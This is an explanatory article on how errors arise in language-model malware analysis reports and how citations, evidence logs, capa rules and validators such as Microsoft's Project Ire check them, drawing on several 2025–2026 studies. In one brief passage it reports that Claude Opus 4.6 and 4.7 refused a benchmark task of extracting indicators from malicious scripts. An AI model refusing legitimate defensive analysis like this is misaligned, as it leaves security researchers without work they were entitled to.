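# Checking AI-Assisted Malware Analysis for Errors

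## How language models analyse malware and where errors enter

Malware analysis means examining a suspicious program to establish what it does, whether it is harmful and how defenders can recognise it on other machines. Analysts seldom have the source code, so they work backwards from a compiled file, which holds instructions for a processor, to something a person can follow. This process, called reverse engineering, is slow. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do part of the work by reading recovered code, running analysis tools and drafting the report.

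Such a report consists mostly of claims, which are single checkable statements such as "this function deletes backups". It usually also lists indicators, which are the file hashes, domains, paths and registry keys that defenders search for elsewhere, and ends with a verdict on whether the file is malicious or benign. A hallucinated finding is a claim that the sample does not support, whether the model invented it or misread a tool's output. People act on these reports, so an invented domain can end up on a blocklist and cut off a legitimate website. An analyst at the German security company G DATA (2026) described convincing AI-generated reports that drew praise online despite being full of mistakes.

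### From file to report

One example is svcmgmt.exe, a file from fast16, a 2005 Windows toolkit built to sabotage the engineering software used to model nuclear weapons. SentinelLABS, the research group of the security company SentinelOne, investigated fast16 and then based a test for language models on it. It described the test in an article that Red Sky Alliance republished as *Beyond Vulnerability Discovery*.

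The first step is unpacking, which recovers a program hidden by a packer. A packer compresses or encrypts the program and attaches a small loader that restores it in memory at run time, so the file on disk shows little more than the loader. The file svcmgmt.exe hides its contents differently. It looks like an ordinary Windows service but carries two further components and a set of encrypted scripts in the programming language Lua, so an analyst who examines only the surface will miss the logic that connects them.

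A disassembler then translates the machine code into individual processor instructions, each with a code address so a reader can find it again. A decompiler produces approximate source code, with loops, conditions and function calls. IDA Pro, a commercial product, and Ghidra, which the US National Security Agency releases for free, do both. Compilation discards most names and data types, so the decompiler has to reconstruct them and sometimes gets them wrong. In the SentinelLABS test, the model works inside IDA Pro, where it renames variables, corrects types and adds the hidden components back into the main file's database.

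All of this is static analysis, which examines a program without running it. Sandboxes and emulation provide evidence from running the code. A sandbox is an isolated machine that runs the sample and records what happens. Emulation executes code, often just a fragment, on a simulated processor.

Next the model has to read the result, which is usually too long to read in full. *TRIAGE-CPG* (Sava, Küchler and colleagues, 2026) reports a median of about 300 functions per program across 1,000 Windows programs, and a maximum of 49,519. Its system therefore ranks functions by a fixed formula before any model sees them. Calling the operating system from the edge of the program's call graph counts for half of a function's score, prominence as a caller for a quarter and length for a quarter. The model reads the top tenth (at least ten functions where the program has that many, and at most 75) and notes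 what each one does, how suspicious it looks and what innocent purpose it might serve.

An agent can then read up to 30 more functions. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model in a loop that receives a tool's output, picks the next action and repeats. The last stage uses only the collected notes to write the report and give a verdict of benign, malicious or suspicious. Suspicious files go on to deeper analysis. In total, the model reads about 40 functions out of an average of 1,000, and the report contains no claims about what is in the others. In development runs, the agent's extra reading cleared up false alarms but did not consistently recover malware that the initial selection had missed.

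The key claim about fast16 concerned its kernel driver, a component that runs with the operating system's own privileges. The driver contains an engine with 101 rules for finding and altering code inside other programs, but it resembles a rootkit, which is malware that hides files or processes. Vitaly Kamluk, who presented the discovery at the Black Hat Asia conference, reported that models from five companies had tried to analyse the sample unaided and had, at best, labelled it a rootkit.

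### Four kinds of error

A tool's output can itself be wrong. *MARS* (Choi, 2026) compared several ways of reaching a verdict on 1,195 Windows and Linux programs. One was a set of fixed rules that added up points for suspicious features. On the Linux files, none of the 298 malicious programs scored above 1.5, while 40 harmless ones reached the alert level of 3.0. One cause was a bonus for certain imported functions, which went to 70 harmless files and 13 malicious ones. The language models in the study did not use that bonus, but a report that quoted such a score accurately would still have misled its reader.

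Models can also misread correct output. Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Is "Knowing It's Malicious" Enough?*, tested seven models on Android apps. One app posed as a tool for gaining Instagram followers, but showed a fake login page and sent the passwords to the attacker's server. One model's report described standard components for notifications and analytics and called the app benign. Understanding seems to be the weak point more generally. Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Reveree*, ran nine models on 88 reverse-engineering puzzles and found that on the hard ones, agents recovered the program's structure but got stuck working out what it meant. Few of the stalled attempts succeeded with a larger budget.

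In overreach, a model draws too strong a conclusion from a true fact. One of the models that Zheng and colleagues tested found WorkManager, Android's ordinary scheduler for background jobs, in a harmless app and reported a channel for receiving an attacker's commands. Choi's prompt warns against a milder version, in which a model concludes that a program has communicated because it contains networking functions, when their presence supports only the claim that it can. Stronger models overreach too. While analysing fast16, GPT-5.6 Sol found that some of the 101 rules also matched two unrelated engineering programs, and proposed that the toolkit was a general compatibility component. It dropped the theory only after testing showed that the matches, though real, did not add up to a meaningful series of changes in those two programs.

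Finally, a verdict can be wrong even when the claims behind it are true. In one of Choi's methods, the model writes claims and a separate formula turns them into a verdict by multiplying each claim's category weight by a severity factor and adding up the results. Choi compared this formula's verdicts on 9,456 stored sets of claims with those from the system's default formula, which also counts the model's confidence and some fixed rules. The two agreed on 49.5% of the verdicts. Both formulas used the same claims, so confirming every claim would not have revealed an error in either set of verdicts.

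Zheng and colleagues manually reviewed 350 reports, written by seven models about 50 malicious apps, and classified the failures. Misread evidence accounted for 3.7% and overreach for 2.6%. In 35.6%, the model found the relevant behaviour but named the wrong type of threat, an error similar to a wrong verdict. The remaining 58% were omissions, in which the report either lacked the decisive evidence or failed to connect it into an account of the attack. Checking a report's written claims cannot catch these omissions. Overreach was probably rare partly because all the apps were malicious, which left less scope for false accusation than harmless files would.

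### Why malware has no automatic test

A programmer who suspects a bug can often settle the matter by triggering it. Security researchers call the triggering input a proof-of-concept, and Anthropic notes that it shows a bug to be reproducible or reachable, though not that an attacker could do harm with it. The puzzles that Benkraouda and colleagues used have a similar property. Each hides a secret string, the flag, and a machine can tell at once whether a submitted flag is right. (Even this proves only the answer. On one of their two puzzle sets, models could produce flags from the challenge description alone, without looking at the program.)

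No such trigger can show that a program is malicious. Ransomware and a backup tool may both encrypt files, and a spying program and a remote-support tool may both capture the screen. They differ in purpose and permission, which the code does not record. Running the sample helps to check individual claims, but it reveals only what happened under the conditions of that run, and malware often checks for a sandbox and withholds its harmful behaviour if it finds one. Microsoft likewise says, in describing its analysis agent Project Ire, that malware classification lacks a computable validator.

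Researchers therefore have to get the correct answers from another source. Sava and colleagues used VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus engines. They counted a file as benign if no engine flagged it and as malware if at least ten did. They excluded files flagged by one to nine engines, so their figures do not cover the disputed files, where an analyst might most want help. Kim, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *SCRIPTIOC-BENCH*, had two experts work through 634 malicious scripts by hand, which gives better answers but takes far more work.

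A correct verdict is also poor evidence that the claims supporting it are correct. Choi trained a simple classifier on five surface features, such as file size and processor type, without access to the programs' code or text. On the Windows files, it reached 93.6% balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on malicious and benign files. The six language models averaged 92.4% when asked directly for a verdict. The classifier had the advantage of training on the same collection, but its score shows that high accuracy was possible on these files without understanding what the programs do.

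### How often current models err

Three studies from autumn 2026 give the most recent figures.

| Study | Task | Model | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sava and colleagues, November 2026 | Verdicts on 600 Windows programs | Gemini 3.1 Pro, best of eight | Cleared 23% of malware; flagged or escalated 6% of benign files |
| Choi, October 2026 | Direct verdicts on 1,195 Windows and Linux programs | Qwen3.5-397B, best of six | 3.8% wrong or unusable |
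| Choi, October 2026 | The same | GPT-OSS-20B, worst of six | 14.1% wrong or unusable |
| Kim and colleagues, September 2026 | Indicators from 634 malicious scripts | GPT-5.6 Terra, highest overall score of ten | 31% of reported indicators false; 38% of real ones missed |

The two sets of verdicts differ in large part because the files differ. In Choi's collection, processor type alone separates most malware from most harmless software, whereas Sava and colleagues balanced their samples by file size within each class. File size makes a large difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a firm malicious verdict for 78% of the smallest malware and 33% of the largest. Models also differ in how readily they call a file malicious. Gemma 4 26B gave that verdict for 88% of the malware, but also for 63% of the benign files.

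The indicator figures come closest to an error rate for individual claims. GPT-5.6 Terra found 92% of the indicators that were directly visible in the script and 35% of those it had to reconstruct by following the script's logic. Small models that failed at reconstruction often copied example indicators from their instructions, which is easy to spot. Stronger models more often produced a slightly garbled version of a real indicator, or a specific, valid-looking domain with no trace in the script. Kim and colleagues warn that these more plausible mistakes may need closer checking, so a check tuned on a weak model could be less effective on a strong one. They also tried Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, which refused the task.

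The evidence on whole reports is weaker. Sava and colleagues had a language model compare each report with threat intelligence from VirusTotal. It judged that 13–22% of reports on malware contained overstated claims, depending on the model that wrote them. The average for reports on benign files was 35%. These estimates are rough because the model judging the reports was also one of the eight being tested.

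Longer investigations introduce further errors. In SentinelOne's *AI vs AI* (2026), two of six model families completed the full fast16 test, and both made real mistakes. BinaryAudit, launched earlier that year by Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026), tests whether models can find backdoors hidden in compiled programs. The leading model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, passed 49% of tasks. Quesma's results page lists the same pass rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which wrongly flagged clean code 17% of the time. All these models date from mid-2026 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

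### Scoring a check

Four numbers describe what any check does to a report. Let N be the number of claims and e the share of them that are false. The check rejects a share c of the false claims (its catch rate) and, by mistake, a share f of the true ones (its wrongful rejection rate). Then:

- false claims that survive = N × e × (1 − c)
- true claims lost = N × (1 − e) × f

In an invented example, a report has 40 claims, of which e = 20% are false, and a check removes c = 60% of the false claims and f = 5% of the true ones. The check removes 4.8 of the 8 false claims and 1.6 of the 32 true ones. Of the 33.6 claims left, 3.2, or about 9.5%, are false. If e were 31%, the error rate that Kim and colleagues measured for indicators, about 16% of the claims left after the same invented check would be false.

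At three minutes per claim, an analyst needs two hours to check all 40 claims by hand. Running the automatic check first and then reading every claim it passes takes about 101 minutes, which saves only 19 minutes. The analyst saves more time by trusting the check and skipping the reading, but then the 9.5% matters.

The formula also shows that a check is not worthwhile if c equals f, because it then deletes the same proportion of true and false claims and leaves the error rate unchanged. The more accurate the model is, the more true claims a check deletes. If e were 5% instead of 20%, the check in the example would remove 1.2 false claims and 1.9 true ones.

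### When two checks miss the same things

A second check can catch false claims that the first misses. If each check misses 40% of false claims, and their misses are unrelated, both miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%. About 1.3 of the eight false claims in the example would then survive both checks.

Suppose, though, that two of the eight false claims concern code inside a packed component that neither check can examine. Each check always misses those two and misses a fifth of the other six, so it still misses 3.2 of the eight overall and its measured catch rate is unchanged. Together the checks let through 2 + 6 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 2.24 claims, or 28%, well above the 16% obtained by multiplying their overall miss rates. If the misses overlapped completely, the second check would catch nothing new. Two unrelated checks with f at 5% would also wrongly reject about 3.1 of the 32 true claims between them.

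Studies have found blind spots of this sort. In tests by Sava and colleagues, programs that were packed or inside a protective wrapper or installer made up 31% of the files, but 44% of the missed malware and 44% of the false alarms. In Choi's study, all six models failed on eleven malicious files because the collection software they shared produced evidence files too large to process, so changing the model could not have helped. Choi also describes an optional second pass in which the same model reviews its claims against the same evidence, but cautions that the errors of the two passes may be correlated.

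Checking one model's results with a different model does not reliably reduce errors. Sava and colleagues sent the files that one model had marked suspicious to a second model and tried all 56 ordered pairs. The second model saw only those files, so it could not catch malware that the first had cleared. The best pair cut the queue of suspicious files from 44 to 35 but wrongly cleared two more pieces of malware. Its overall score rose by half a percentage point, which is less than the variation between repeated runs of a single model.

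The five models that identified fast16 as a rootkit and went no further came from five different companies, so a vote among them would have been unanimous but wrong. According to SentinelLABS, most human reverse engineers reached the same wrong conclusion when they first examined the sample.

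## MalEval: testing whether models can cite the code behind a claim

A claim is much easier to check if the report states where in the program to look, so one simple rule is that every claim must name the function or code address behind it. An analyst who doubts that a program deletes backups can then open that address in a disassembler and read a few dozen lines, instead of searching the whole program for code that may not be there. The rule addresses faults that *LCC-LLM* (2026), which describes a system for static malware analysis, lists in current model-written work, including unsupported indicators, hallucinated threat claims and incomplete evidence from the code. Microsoft's Project Ire keeps a log of such evidence, SentinelLABS ties the findings in its reports to addresses, and the LUMEN system automatically filters out bad addresses.

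An address identifies code only within one exact file, so the report must also give the file's hash. If the program is packed, the report must make clear whether the address refers to the file on disk or to the unpacked copy. Function names are less dependable than addresses because an agent may have made them up. A name like "deleteBackups" could be a model's guess at what the function does. Some claims, such as "The program never contacts a server," have no address because they are about all of the code, and no single function can support them.

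### Three tests of a citation

The easiest test to run is the existence test, which checks whether the program has a function at the cited address. A script can quickly compare each citation with the list of functions that the disassembler recovered. This catches only invented and garbled addresses.

The content test checks whether the code at that address does what the claim describes. A script can do part of this by searching for a specific Windows function call or piece of text that the claim mentions. But an analyst or another model usually has to read the code to tell whether a loop encrypts data or only compresses it.

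The support test costs the most. It asks whether the program can reach the code, and whether the code, seen in its place in the program, supports the behaviour in the report. A script can approximate the reachability part. Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Classification*, did so for MalEval, their benchmark for reports on Android malware. Their script lists the entry points, which are the functions that Android itself can start, and follows every call it can find from there. The apps had 733 entry points each on average, and the search cut the collection from 3,187,032 functions to 689,232. (Those totals imply a reduction of 78%. The paper gives 66%, which may be an average across apps.)

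A function outside the reachable set may still run, because the search can miss code that the app downloads later and calls made by reflection, where a program looks up a function by name while running. A failed search is therefore a reason to look again, not proof that the claim is false. The search also includes some calls that the program's data types allow but that never happen.

Deciding whether reachable code supports a behaviour takes judgement, more for some behaviours than for others. The standard labels for behaviours are the techniques in ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviours run by the US non-profit MITRE. Xuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Adversary Tactics and Techniques in Malware Binaries with an LLM Agent*, point out that some techniques depend only on an action. Code that lists the running processes counts as Process Discovery whatever its purpose.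 But Data Staged applies only when a program gathers data to send it out, so a function that collects files isn't enough evidence without some sign of what happens to the files next.

### A real function with the wrong label

Xuan and colleagues describe a Windows program containing a function that the disassembler lists as sub_4016A0, a placeholder name made from its address. Security software often monitors a program through hooks, which are small changes to system libraries that divert calls so the software can inspect them. sub_4016A0 removes these hooks by restoring the original instructions.

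Suppose a report claims, "The function at 0x4016A0 removes hooks from system libraries, which is Indicator Removal." The citation passes the existence test because the function exists, and it passes the content test because the function does remove hooks. The function is also reachable through a chain of calls. But the citation fails the support test, because Indicator Removal means deleting or altering the traces of an attack, such as log entries, and this function doesn't do that. The correct technique is Impair Defenses. A defender who trusted the wrong label might search for deleted logs and never check whether the security software still worked.

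Claude 3.7 Sonnet made this mistake. When Xuan and colleagues asked it which techniques the surrounding code showed, it named Impair Defenses and four wrong ones, including Indicator Removal. They then gave it the definition of Indicator Removal and asked for a yes or no, and it still answered yes. They think the model relied on the shared idea of "removal".

### The MalEval benchmark

MalEval applies tests of this kind to whole reports. The 2026 revision of the study, *Is "Knowing It's Malicious" Enough?*, covers 230 malicious apps and 25 benign ones, while the 2025 version had 255 malicious and 25 benign. In the 2025 collection, most of the malware came from MalRadar, an archive of documented Android malware, and 33 samples came from reports published after July 2024. The benign apps stand in for false alarms. Zheng and colleagues chose recent apps because detectors trained on older data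 often misjudge new software, but they did not require that a detector had flagged them.

The correct answers come from reports by security experts. For the 2025 version, a language model sorted the contents of each report into 12 categories of behaviour, such as remote control and theft of private data, and kept the supporting passages. People then checked the results. The revision uses 62 reports for 230 malicious apps, so many apps must share a report, and an app may lack something its family's report describes. Choosing archived families without known variants reduced this problem. Xuan and colleagues rejected family-level labels for their own tests because members of a family can use different techniques.

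The benchmark has four tasks, modelled on an analyst's work:

- Function prioritisation: the model scores each reachable function for suspicion. To test the scores, a script removes the top tenth of functions and measures how much confidence a separate classifier loses in the malware's category.
- Evidence attribution: the model identifies the evidence of malicious behaviour in the code.
- Behaviour synthesis: the model writes a report that lists behaviours, the evidence for each and the functions involved.
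- Sample discrimination: the model decides whether the app is malicious, ideally clearing the benign apps without clearing any malware.

The model first summarises each function, taking into account the functions that call it and those it calls, and then writes its report from the summaries rather than directly from the code. This makes a long program manageable, but it affects how far one of the citation scores can be trusted.

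### Real citations, missing evidence

In the 2026 version, 69–93% of the functions that models cited existed, depending on the model. Language models acting as judges scored how well the cited functions supported the claims, and gave 58–92%. Evidence attribution went much worse, with F1 scores of 7–30%. (F1 combines precision and recall, and is high only when both are.)

These results are compatible because a report can cite real functions that support minor claims while leaving out the code that defines the attack.

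The 2025 version gives comparable scores model by model:

| Model | Cited functions that exist | Support for claims | Evidence coverage score | Benign apps cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69% | 61% | 37 | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 93% | 82% | 55 | 16% |
| Qwen3 32B | 87% | 78% | 69 | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% | 85% | 42 | 56% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 75% | 52 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91% | 88% | 42 | 60% |
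| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89% | 82% | 55 | 92% |

The coverage score was the earlier measure of evidence attribution. It is the share of an app's sensitive system calls that appear in the functions the model selected, divided by the share of functions selected. A model scores higher by covering more calls with fewer functions, so the score is useful for ranking models but is not a success rate. It barely changed when Zheng and colleagues withheld information about neighbouring functions, and they concluded that models can spot sensitive calls by name without understanding their role. But withholding the same information lowered scores for picking out the decisive functions by between a fifth and nearly a half.

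The support score is probably too generous. In the 2025 version, the judge, GPT-5 mini, compared each claim with a summary of the cited function that the tested model had written itself. If the model misread the function and repeated the mistake in its report, the claim would match the summary, and the judge would not have the code it needed to catch the error. A high score therefore shows that a report is consistent with the model's own summaries, which is a weaker result than passing the content test.

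The models' citations got worse when Zheng and colleagues added each app's package details, components and signing certificate. The existence score fell for all seven models, with Gemini 2.5 Flash dropping from 91% to 77%. They attribute the drop to confusion between component names and function names. The extra information helped six of the seven models clear more benign apps, but five of the seven also cleared more malware.

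A model sometimes cites the wrong code for a correct claim. DeepSeek-V3 correctly reported that one piece of malware gained full control of the phone, but cited scripts and a command that loosened file permissions, which were only preparation. The malware gained control by downloading and running exploit code, which the model's report did not mention. An analyst following the citation would have found real code that did roughly what the report said, and might have stopped checking.

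In the 2026 review of failed reports, the omissions were either missing evidence (34.5% of all failures) or broken attack chains (23.6%). In one example of a broken chain, an app placed a fake screen over a financial app, collected the user's login details and sent them to the attacker's server. The model reported that the app stole credentials and monitored notifications, but didn't connect these actions to the financial app or the server. It classified the app as spyware, while the experts had classified it as a trojan. Every citation in a report like this could still pass all three tests.

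Zheng and colleagues conclude that models have persistent trouble finding evidence and assembling attack chains, and that future systems need reasoning an analyst can verify. Newer models have superseded all seven in the table, so the scores are a poor guide to current performance. The data remain useful, and *Malaika* (2026) uses them to measure what a reviewer agent adds.

### Techniques in programs without names

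Besides removing names, compilation can add thousands of functions that the attacker never wrote. The source code of the Conti ransomware has 505 functions, for instance, while the compiled file has 5,067. TTPDetect, the agent that Xuan and colleagues built, assigns ATT&CK techniques to individual functions in such files, so each label cites a specific function.

It begins by using a model to name and summarise every function, starting with those that call no others and working upwards. It then chooses which functions to examine for which techniques, since there are too many combinations to test them all. A search tool finds the functions whose code most resembles each technique's description. Separately, a model lists every technique that a function might conceivably show, with a confidence score. Only pairs that pass both steps go further, which leaves 86% fewer pairs than the search tool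 alone.

For each remaining pair, an agent retrieves functions that call the candidate or are called by it until it has enough context to decide. It then works through a checklist for that technique, which a model prepared in advance from the ATT&CK catalogue. The checklist covers what the technique requires, what counts for and against it, and how it differs from similar techniques. This process automates the support test, and in the hook example it led the agent to reject Indicator Removal.

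Xuan and colleagues used 18 malware projects whose source code had leaked, eight for Linux and ten for Windows, so that they could establish reliable answers. Two of the researchers labelled the functions independently, citing code as evidence, and settled their disagreements by discussion. They then compiled the projects and removed the names. The main test required 2,534 yes-or-no decisions, one for each pairing of 14 techniques with 181 functions. Some of the functions showed none of the techniques.

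| Method, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt, code without names | 72.3% | 68.5% |
| Simple prompt, with model-written names and summaries | 82.9% | 75.0% |
| TTPDetect without exploring other functions | 85.4% | 74.3% |
| TTPDetect without the checklist | 77.8% | 86.6% |
| Full TTPDetect | 93.3% | 93.8% |

The ablations suggest that looking at neighbouring functions mainly helps to find true techniques, while the checklist mainly removes false ones. However, the checklist also rejects some correct labels. For Indicator Removal, it raised precision from 50% to 100% but lowered recall from 90% to 70%. Gaps in the checklist can also cause errors. Precision was only 62.5% for Boot or Logon Autostart Execution because the agent confused it with scheduled tasks, and the checklist did not explain the difference.

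Results on complete malware files were a little lower. Across eight files, TTPDetect reported 95 techniques, and manual review confirmed 83, a precision of 87.4%. Expert reports existed for only two of the files. They listed seven techniques that were present in the code, and TTPDetect found six. The number of techniques in the other files is unknown, so recall can't be calculated across all eight. The leaked source code may also have been in the model's training data, although the two malware families with expert reports appeared after its training cutoff. Results also depend on the model used. With GPT-4.1, function-level precision was 89.5% and recall was 77.9%.

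### Turning a claim into a rule

Unlike TTPDetect, which still relies on a model's judgement, the free tool capa relies on written rules that a machine can apply again at any time. It disassembles a program and extracts features that an analyst would recognise, such as system calls, numbers and pieces of text. It then looks for the combinations that its rules describe (Ballenthin and Raabe, 2020).

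capa's rule for creating a TCP socket, a common type of network connection, requires the numbers 6, 1 and 2 and a call to one of two Windows networking functions. These must all occur in the same basic block, a short run of instructions with no branches inside it. Other rules search a whole function or file. On request, capa shows the exact location of every feature that produced a match. Rules can also list files and addresses where they should match, which lets developers test them. capa has more than 890 built-in rules, according to Mandiant's *Extract capabilities from executable files*.

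A match automatically passes the existence test, and passes the content test for the features in the rule, but it may still fail the support test. Ballenthin and Raabe use "capability" to mean that a program contains the code for a behaviour, even if that code doesn't run every time. They note that different disassemblers can extract different features and so give different results, though they rarely find this a serious problem. Packed malware usually needs to be unpacked before analysis.

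Writing capa rules takes an experienced reverse engineer, and the handwritten set covers only 148 ATT&CK techniques and sub-techniques. In *Supplier-Independent Capability Verification of Software and Firmware with AI-Driven ATT&CK Mapping*, Petingola, Ding and colleagues used language models to write more rules. One agent studies sandbox observations and documentation for a technique, then describes the traces it should leave in a program's code. Another agent turns the description into a capa rule. A validator checks the rule's syntax and returns any errors for the agent to fix.

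GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini each produced syntactically valid rules for 262 techniques and sub-techniques, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for 233. On a collection of 878 programs, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rules agreed best with the handwritten ones, with average precision of 58% and recall of 57% over 44 techniques. GPT-5's rules averaged 45% precision and 33% recall over 42 techniques. In a comparison that also used sandbox results, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rules for reading the Windows registry and shutting down the system matched the labels perfectly, while 19 techniques had no correct matches.

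Petingola and colleagues stress that these figures measure agreement, not correctness. Handwritten rules and sandbox observations are both incomplete. The main reason for the project is the techniques that handwritten rules don't cover, and the comparison with existing rules offers no evidence either way about those.

They also hid SUNBURST, the backdoor from the 2020 SolarWinds attack, inside a legitimate automotive program. Of the ten types of capability in their comparison, the handwritten rules detected one, and each of the four models' rule sets detected three. Together, the models' rules covered nine, missing only virtual machine detection, which was the one capability the handwritten rules found. They report no comparison with a clean copy of the automotive program, so some of these matches may have come from the legitimate code.

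Even so, rules have a practical advantage over sentences in a report. A second analyst can run the same rule on the same file, using the same version of the tool, and see whether it matches at the stated address. A bad rule will repeat its mistake every time, so a person still has to review it. But that review can serve for every later file, whereas a claim in prose has to be checked again for each one.

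### The effect on analyst time

None of these studies timed an analyst. The 2025 version of MalEval has a Workload Reduction Score, which averages one measure based on report quality and citations and another based on the accuracy of verdicts and malware categories. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's top score of 50.7% therefore does not mean that it halved anyone's work. In the 2026 version, Zheng and colleagues report a computing time of about 31 minutes per app. TTPDetect's 86% reduction in candidate pairs also saves computing, but Xuan and colleagues did not measure how long people took to review its findings. The studies of model-written rules do not report how long an expert needs to correct them.

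The existence test by itself saves little time, roughly 12 minutes out of two hours in a simple example. If a report has 40 claims, each with one citation, and a tenth of the citations point to functions that don't exist, a script can reject four claims immediately. The analyst would otherwise spend about three minutes on each. The other 36 claims still need the content and support tests.

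## Project Ire: checking a report against its evidence log

A code address leads an analyst to the code behind a claim, but it doesn't show how the model got from that code to its conclusion. Project Ire, an agent that Microsoft announced in August 2025, records the steps in between. Ire receives a file with no information about its origin or purpose, reverse-engineers it and classifies it as malicious or benign. As it works, it adds its findings to a log that Microsoft calls the "chain of evidence". A validator can then compare the finished report with the log, so a claim that the model made up while writing should stand out.

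### How Ire builds the log

According to Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale*, the work begins with triage, in which automated tools identify the file's type and structure and pick out areas for closer inspection. Ire then uses Ghidra and angr, another toolkit for analysing compiled programs, to reconstruct the control flow graph, a map of the paths the program can take. Each point on the map is a short run of instructions, and each line is a jump the program can make from one point to another. The graph forms the core of the agent's memory and guides the rest of the analysis.

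Next, the model works through the key functions and summarises what each one does. It can use several decompilers, a search tool for technical documentation and sandboxes that examine a program's memory. Each result goes into the log. Security teams can use the log to review a verdict, and developers can use it to trace a misclassification to the step where it began. In Help Net Security's *Project Ire*, Mike Walker, a research manager at Microsoft, called a detailed audit trail critical for investigating the system's reasoning.

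Microsoft published extracts from two of the reports. One describes a rootkit and refers to functions by names such as HttpGetRequestAndResponse_174a4. The number at the end appears to be the function's location, and the words before it are probably a model's label. According to the report, this function sends web requests and reads the replies, which malware could use to receive commands or send stolen data. Other functions send requests to device drivers, and Ire could not determine whether they were harmful.

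Microsoft's own summary of the case is less careful. It lists web-based command and control among the features Ire identified, but the extract shows only that the program can make web requests. The summary may draw on evidence outside the extract. If not, it overstates the finding. A validator is supposed to catch that kind of error, but this one would have been introduced after the validator had finished, when someone condensed the report for readers.

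### What the validator compares

The validator checks the report's claims against the log and draws on statements by the malware reverse engineers on the Ire team. The log and the statements help catch different errors.

Suppose a report claims that a program sends saved passwords to a remote server. The log has entries for one function that reads saved passwords and another that sends web requests, but no evidence that the passwords reach the second function. Comparing the report with the log should reveal that the claim is not fully supported.

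Suppose the log records that a function measures how long its own instructions take to run, and the report calls this anti-debugging, meaning code that detects or obstructs the tools analysts use to step through a program. The log confirms the measurement but not its purpose. An expert could add that some malware times itself to detect a debugger, because programs run more slowly under one, but that ordinary software also does this to measure performance. The report would then need more evidence before calling the function anti-debugging. Of the three tests of a citation, the log helps mainly with content and the expert statements with support.

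Microsoft gives no examples of the statements and does not explain how the validator matches them to claims. The 2025 post describes the validator as a tool that Ire can call, so it is unclear whether Ire called it for every file. A later version of the project page, Microsoft's *Project Ire*, describes a built-in validator that checks the final report. According to the page, every claim is tied to something Ire observed, and the validator keeps the report from going beyond the evidence.

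### The antivirus killer and the two interrupts

Microsoft describes the validator catching one error, which is in the other published report. The sample, which Microsoft labels HackTool:Win64/KillAV!MTB, disables antivirus software. One of its functions registers the process names of security products, such as avp.exe and 360Tray.exe. It calls another function that shuts down running processes whose names contain particular strings. Ire found both functions and correctly called the file malicious.

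The mistake concerned a function listed in Ire's report as check_and_handle_special_state_14000502c. The function checks a global variable, which code throughout the program can use, and triggers a software interrupt if certain conditions are not met. A software interrupt is an instruction that interrupts the program's normal flow and hands control to the operating system, with a number indicating the reason. This function uses two, int 0x29 and int 0x3, which Ire suggested might be there to detect or interfere with debugging.

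Both have ordinary uses. Microsoft describes int 0x29 in its programming documentation as the instruction behind "fast fail", which lets a program end itself at once when its memory may be corrupted. Normal error handling is unsafe at that point because the handler may depend on the damaged memory. The program puts a code for the type of failure in a processor register and executes the interrupt, and Windows ends the process without running any of the program's own exception handlers. If a debugger is present, Windows first lets it examine the program, so the instruction would be a poor way to keep debuggers out.

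The other interrupt, int 0x3, is the standard breakpoint, which pauses a program so that a developer can inspect it. The processor reference *INT n/INTO/INT3/INT1* notes that Intel recommends the instruction for software breakpoints. Microsoft provides a built-in command, __debugbreak, that has much the same effect. Malware can misuse breakpoints too, for example by triggering one to see whether a debugger responds, so the interrupts alone don't rule out anti-debugging. But the function checks a value and stops the program if the value is wrong, which also fits an ordinary safety check, and Microsoft confirms that Ire misidentified the function.

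The validator marked the claim as unsupported but did not remove it. The published report still raises the possibility of anti-debugging, followed by a note that Ire could not fully validate this against the expert statements. Flagging claims instead of deleting them keeps a true claim in the report if the validator makes a mistake, but an analyst still has to read each flagged claim and decide what to do with it. In this case the decision mattered little, because the verdict was based on the code that shuts down antivirus programs.

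The note's wording suggests that the validator flags a claim when it finds no expert statement to support it. If so, it could also flag a correct claim about a technique that no expert has described yet. Microsoft doesn't report how often this happens, which would be useful to know because analysts most need the report to be right about new techniques.

Microsoft eventually fixed the problem by updating the decompiler rules. The company does not specify the change, but one possible rule would show int 0x29 as a named call to the fast-fail routine, so the model would have less to guess. Like a capa rule, an updated decompiler rule applies to every later file that contains the same pattern.

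### Two evaluations

Microsoft tested Ire on two collections of files in 2025. In the easier collection, the malicious files came from Living off the Land Drivers, a public database of Windows drivers that attackers use to get around security controls, and the benign files came from Windows Update. Ire classified 90% of the files in this collection correctly.

The harder test used nearly 4,000 files that none of Microsoft's automated systems could classify and that were waiting for manual review by expert reverse engineers. The files were newer than the training data of the models Ire used, so the models could not have been trained on published analyses of them.

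| | Windows drivers | Hard files |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Recall | 0.83 | 0.26 |
| Benign files wrongly flagged | 2% | 4% |

On the harder test, nearly nine in ten of the files Ire flagged were malicious (its precision), but it flagged only about a quarter of the malware (its recall). The two measures are easy to confuse, and Help Net Security reported the precision figure as recall, saying that Ire had correctly flagged nearly nine in ten malicious files.

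Microsoft does not give the share of malware among the hard files, but the three figures imply it. Let p be that share. Ire flagged 26% of the malware and 4% of the benign files, so precision is:

0.26p ÷ (0.26p + 0.04(1 − p)) = 0.89

Solving for p gives about 0.55. For a round 4,000 files, that leads to these estimates:

| | Flagged as malicious | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 580 | 1,640 | 2,220 |
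| Benign files | 70 | 1,710 | 1,780 |
| Total | 650 | 3,350 | 4,000 |

Depending on how the published figures were rounded, malware made up between 50% and 60% of the files, and Ire missed about 1,480 to 1,790 malicious files and raised about 65 to 80 false alarms.

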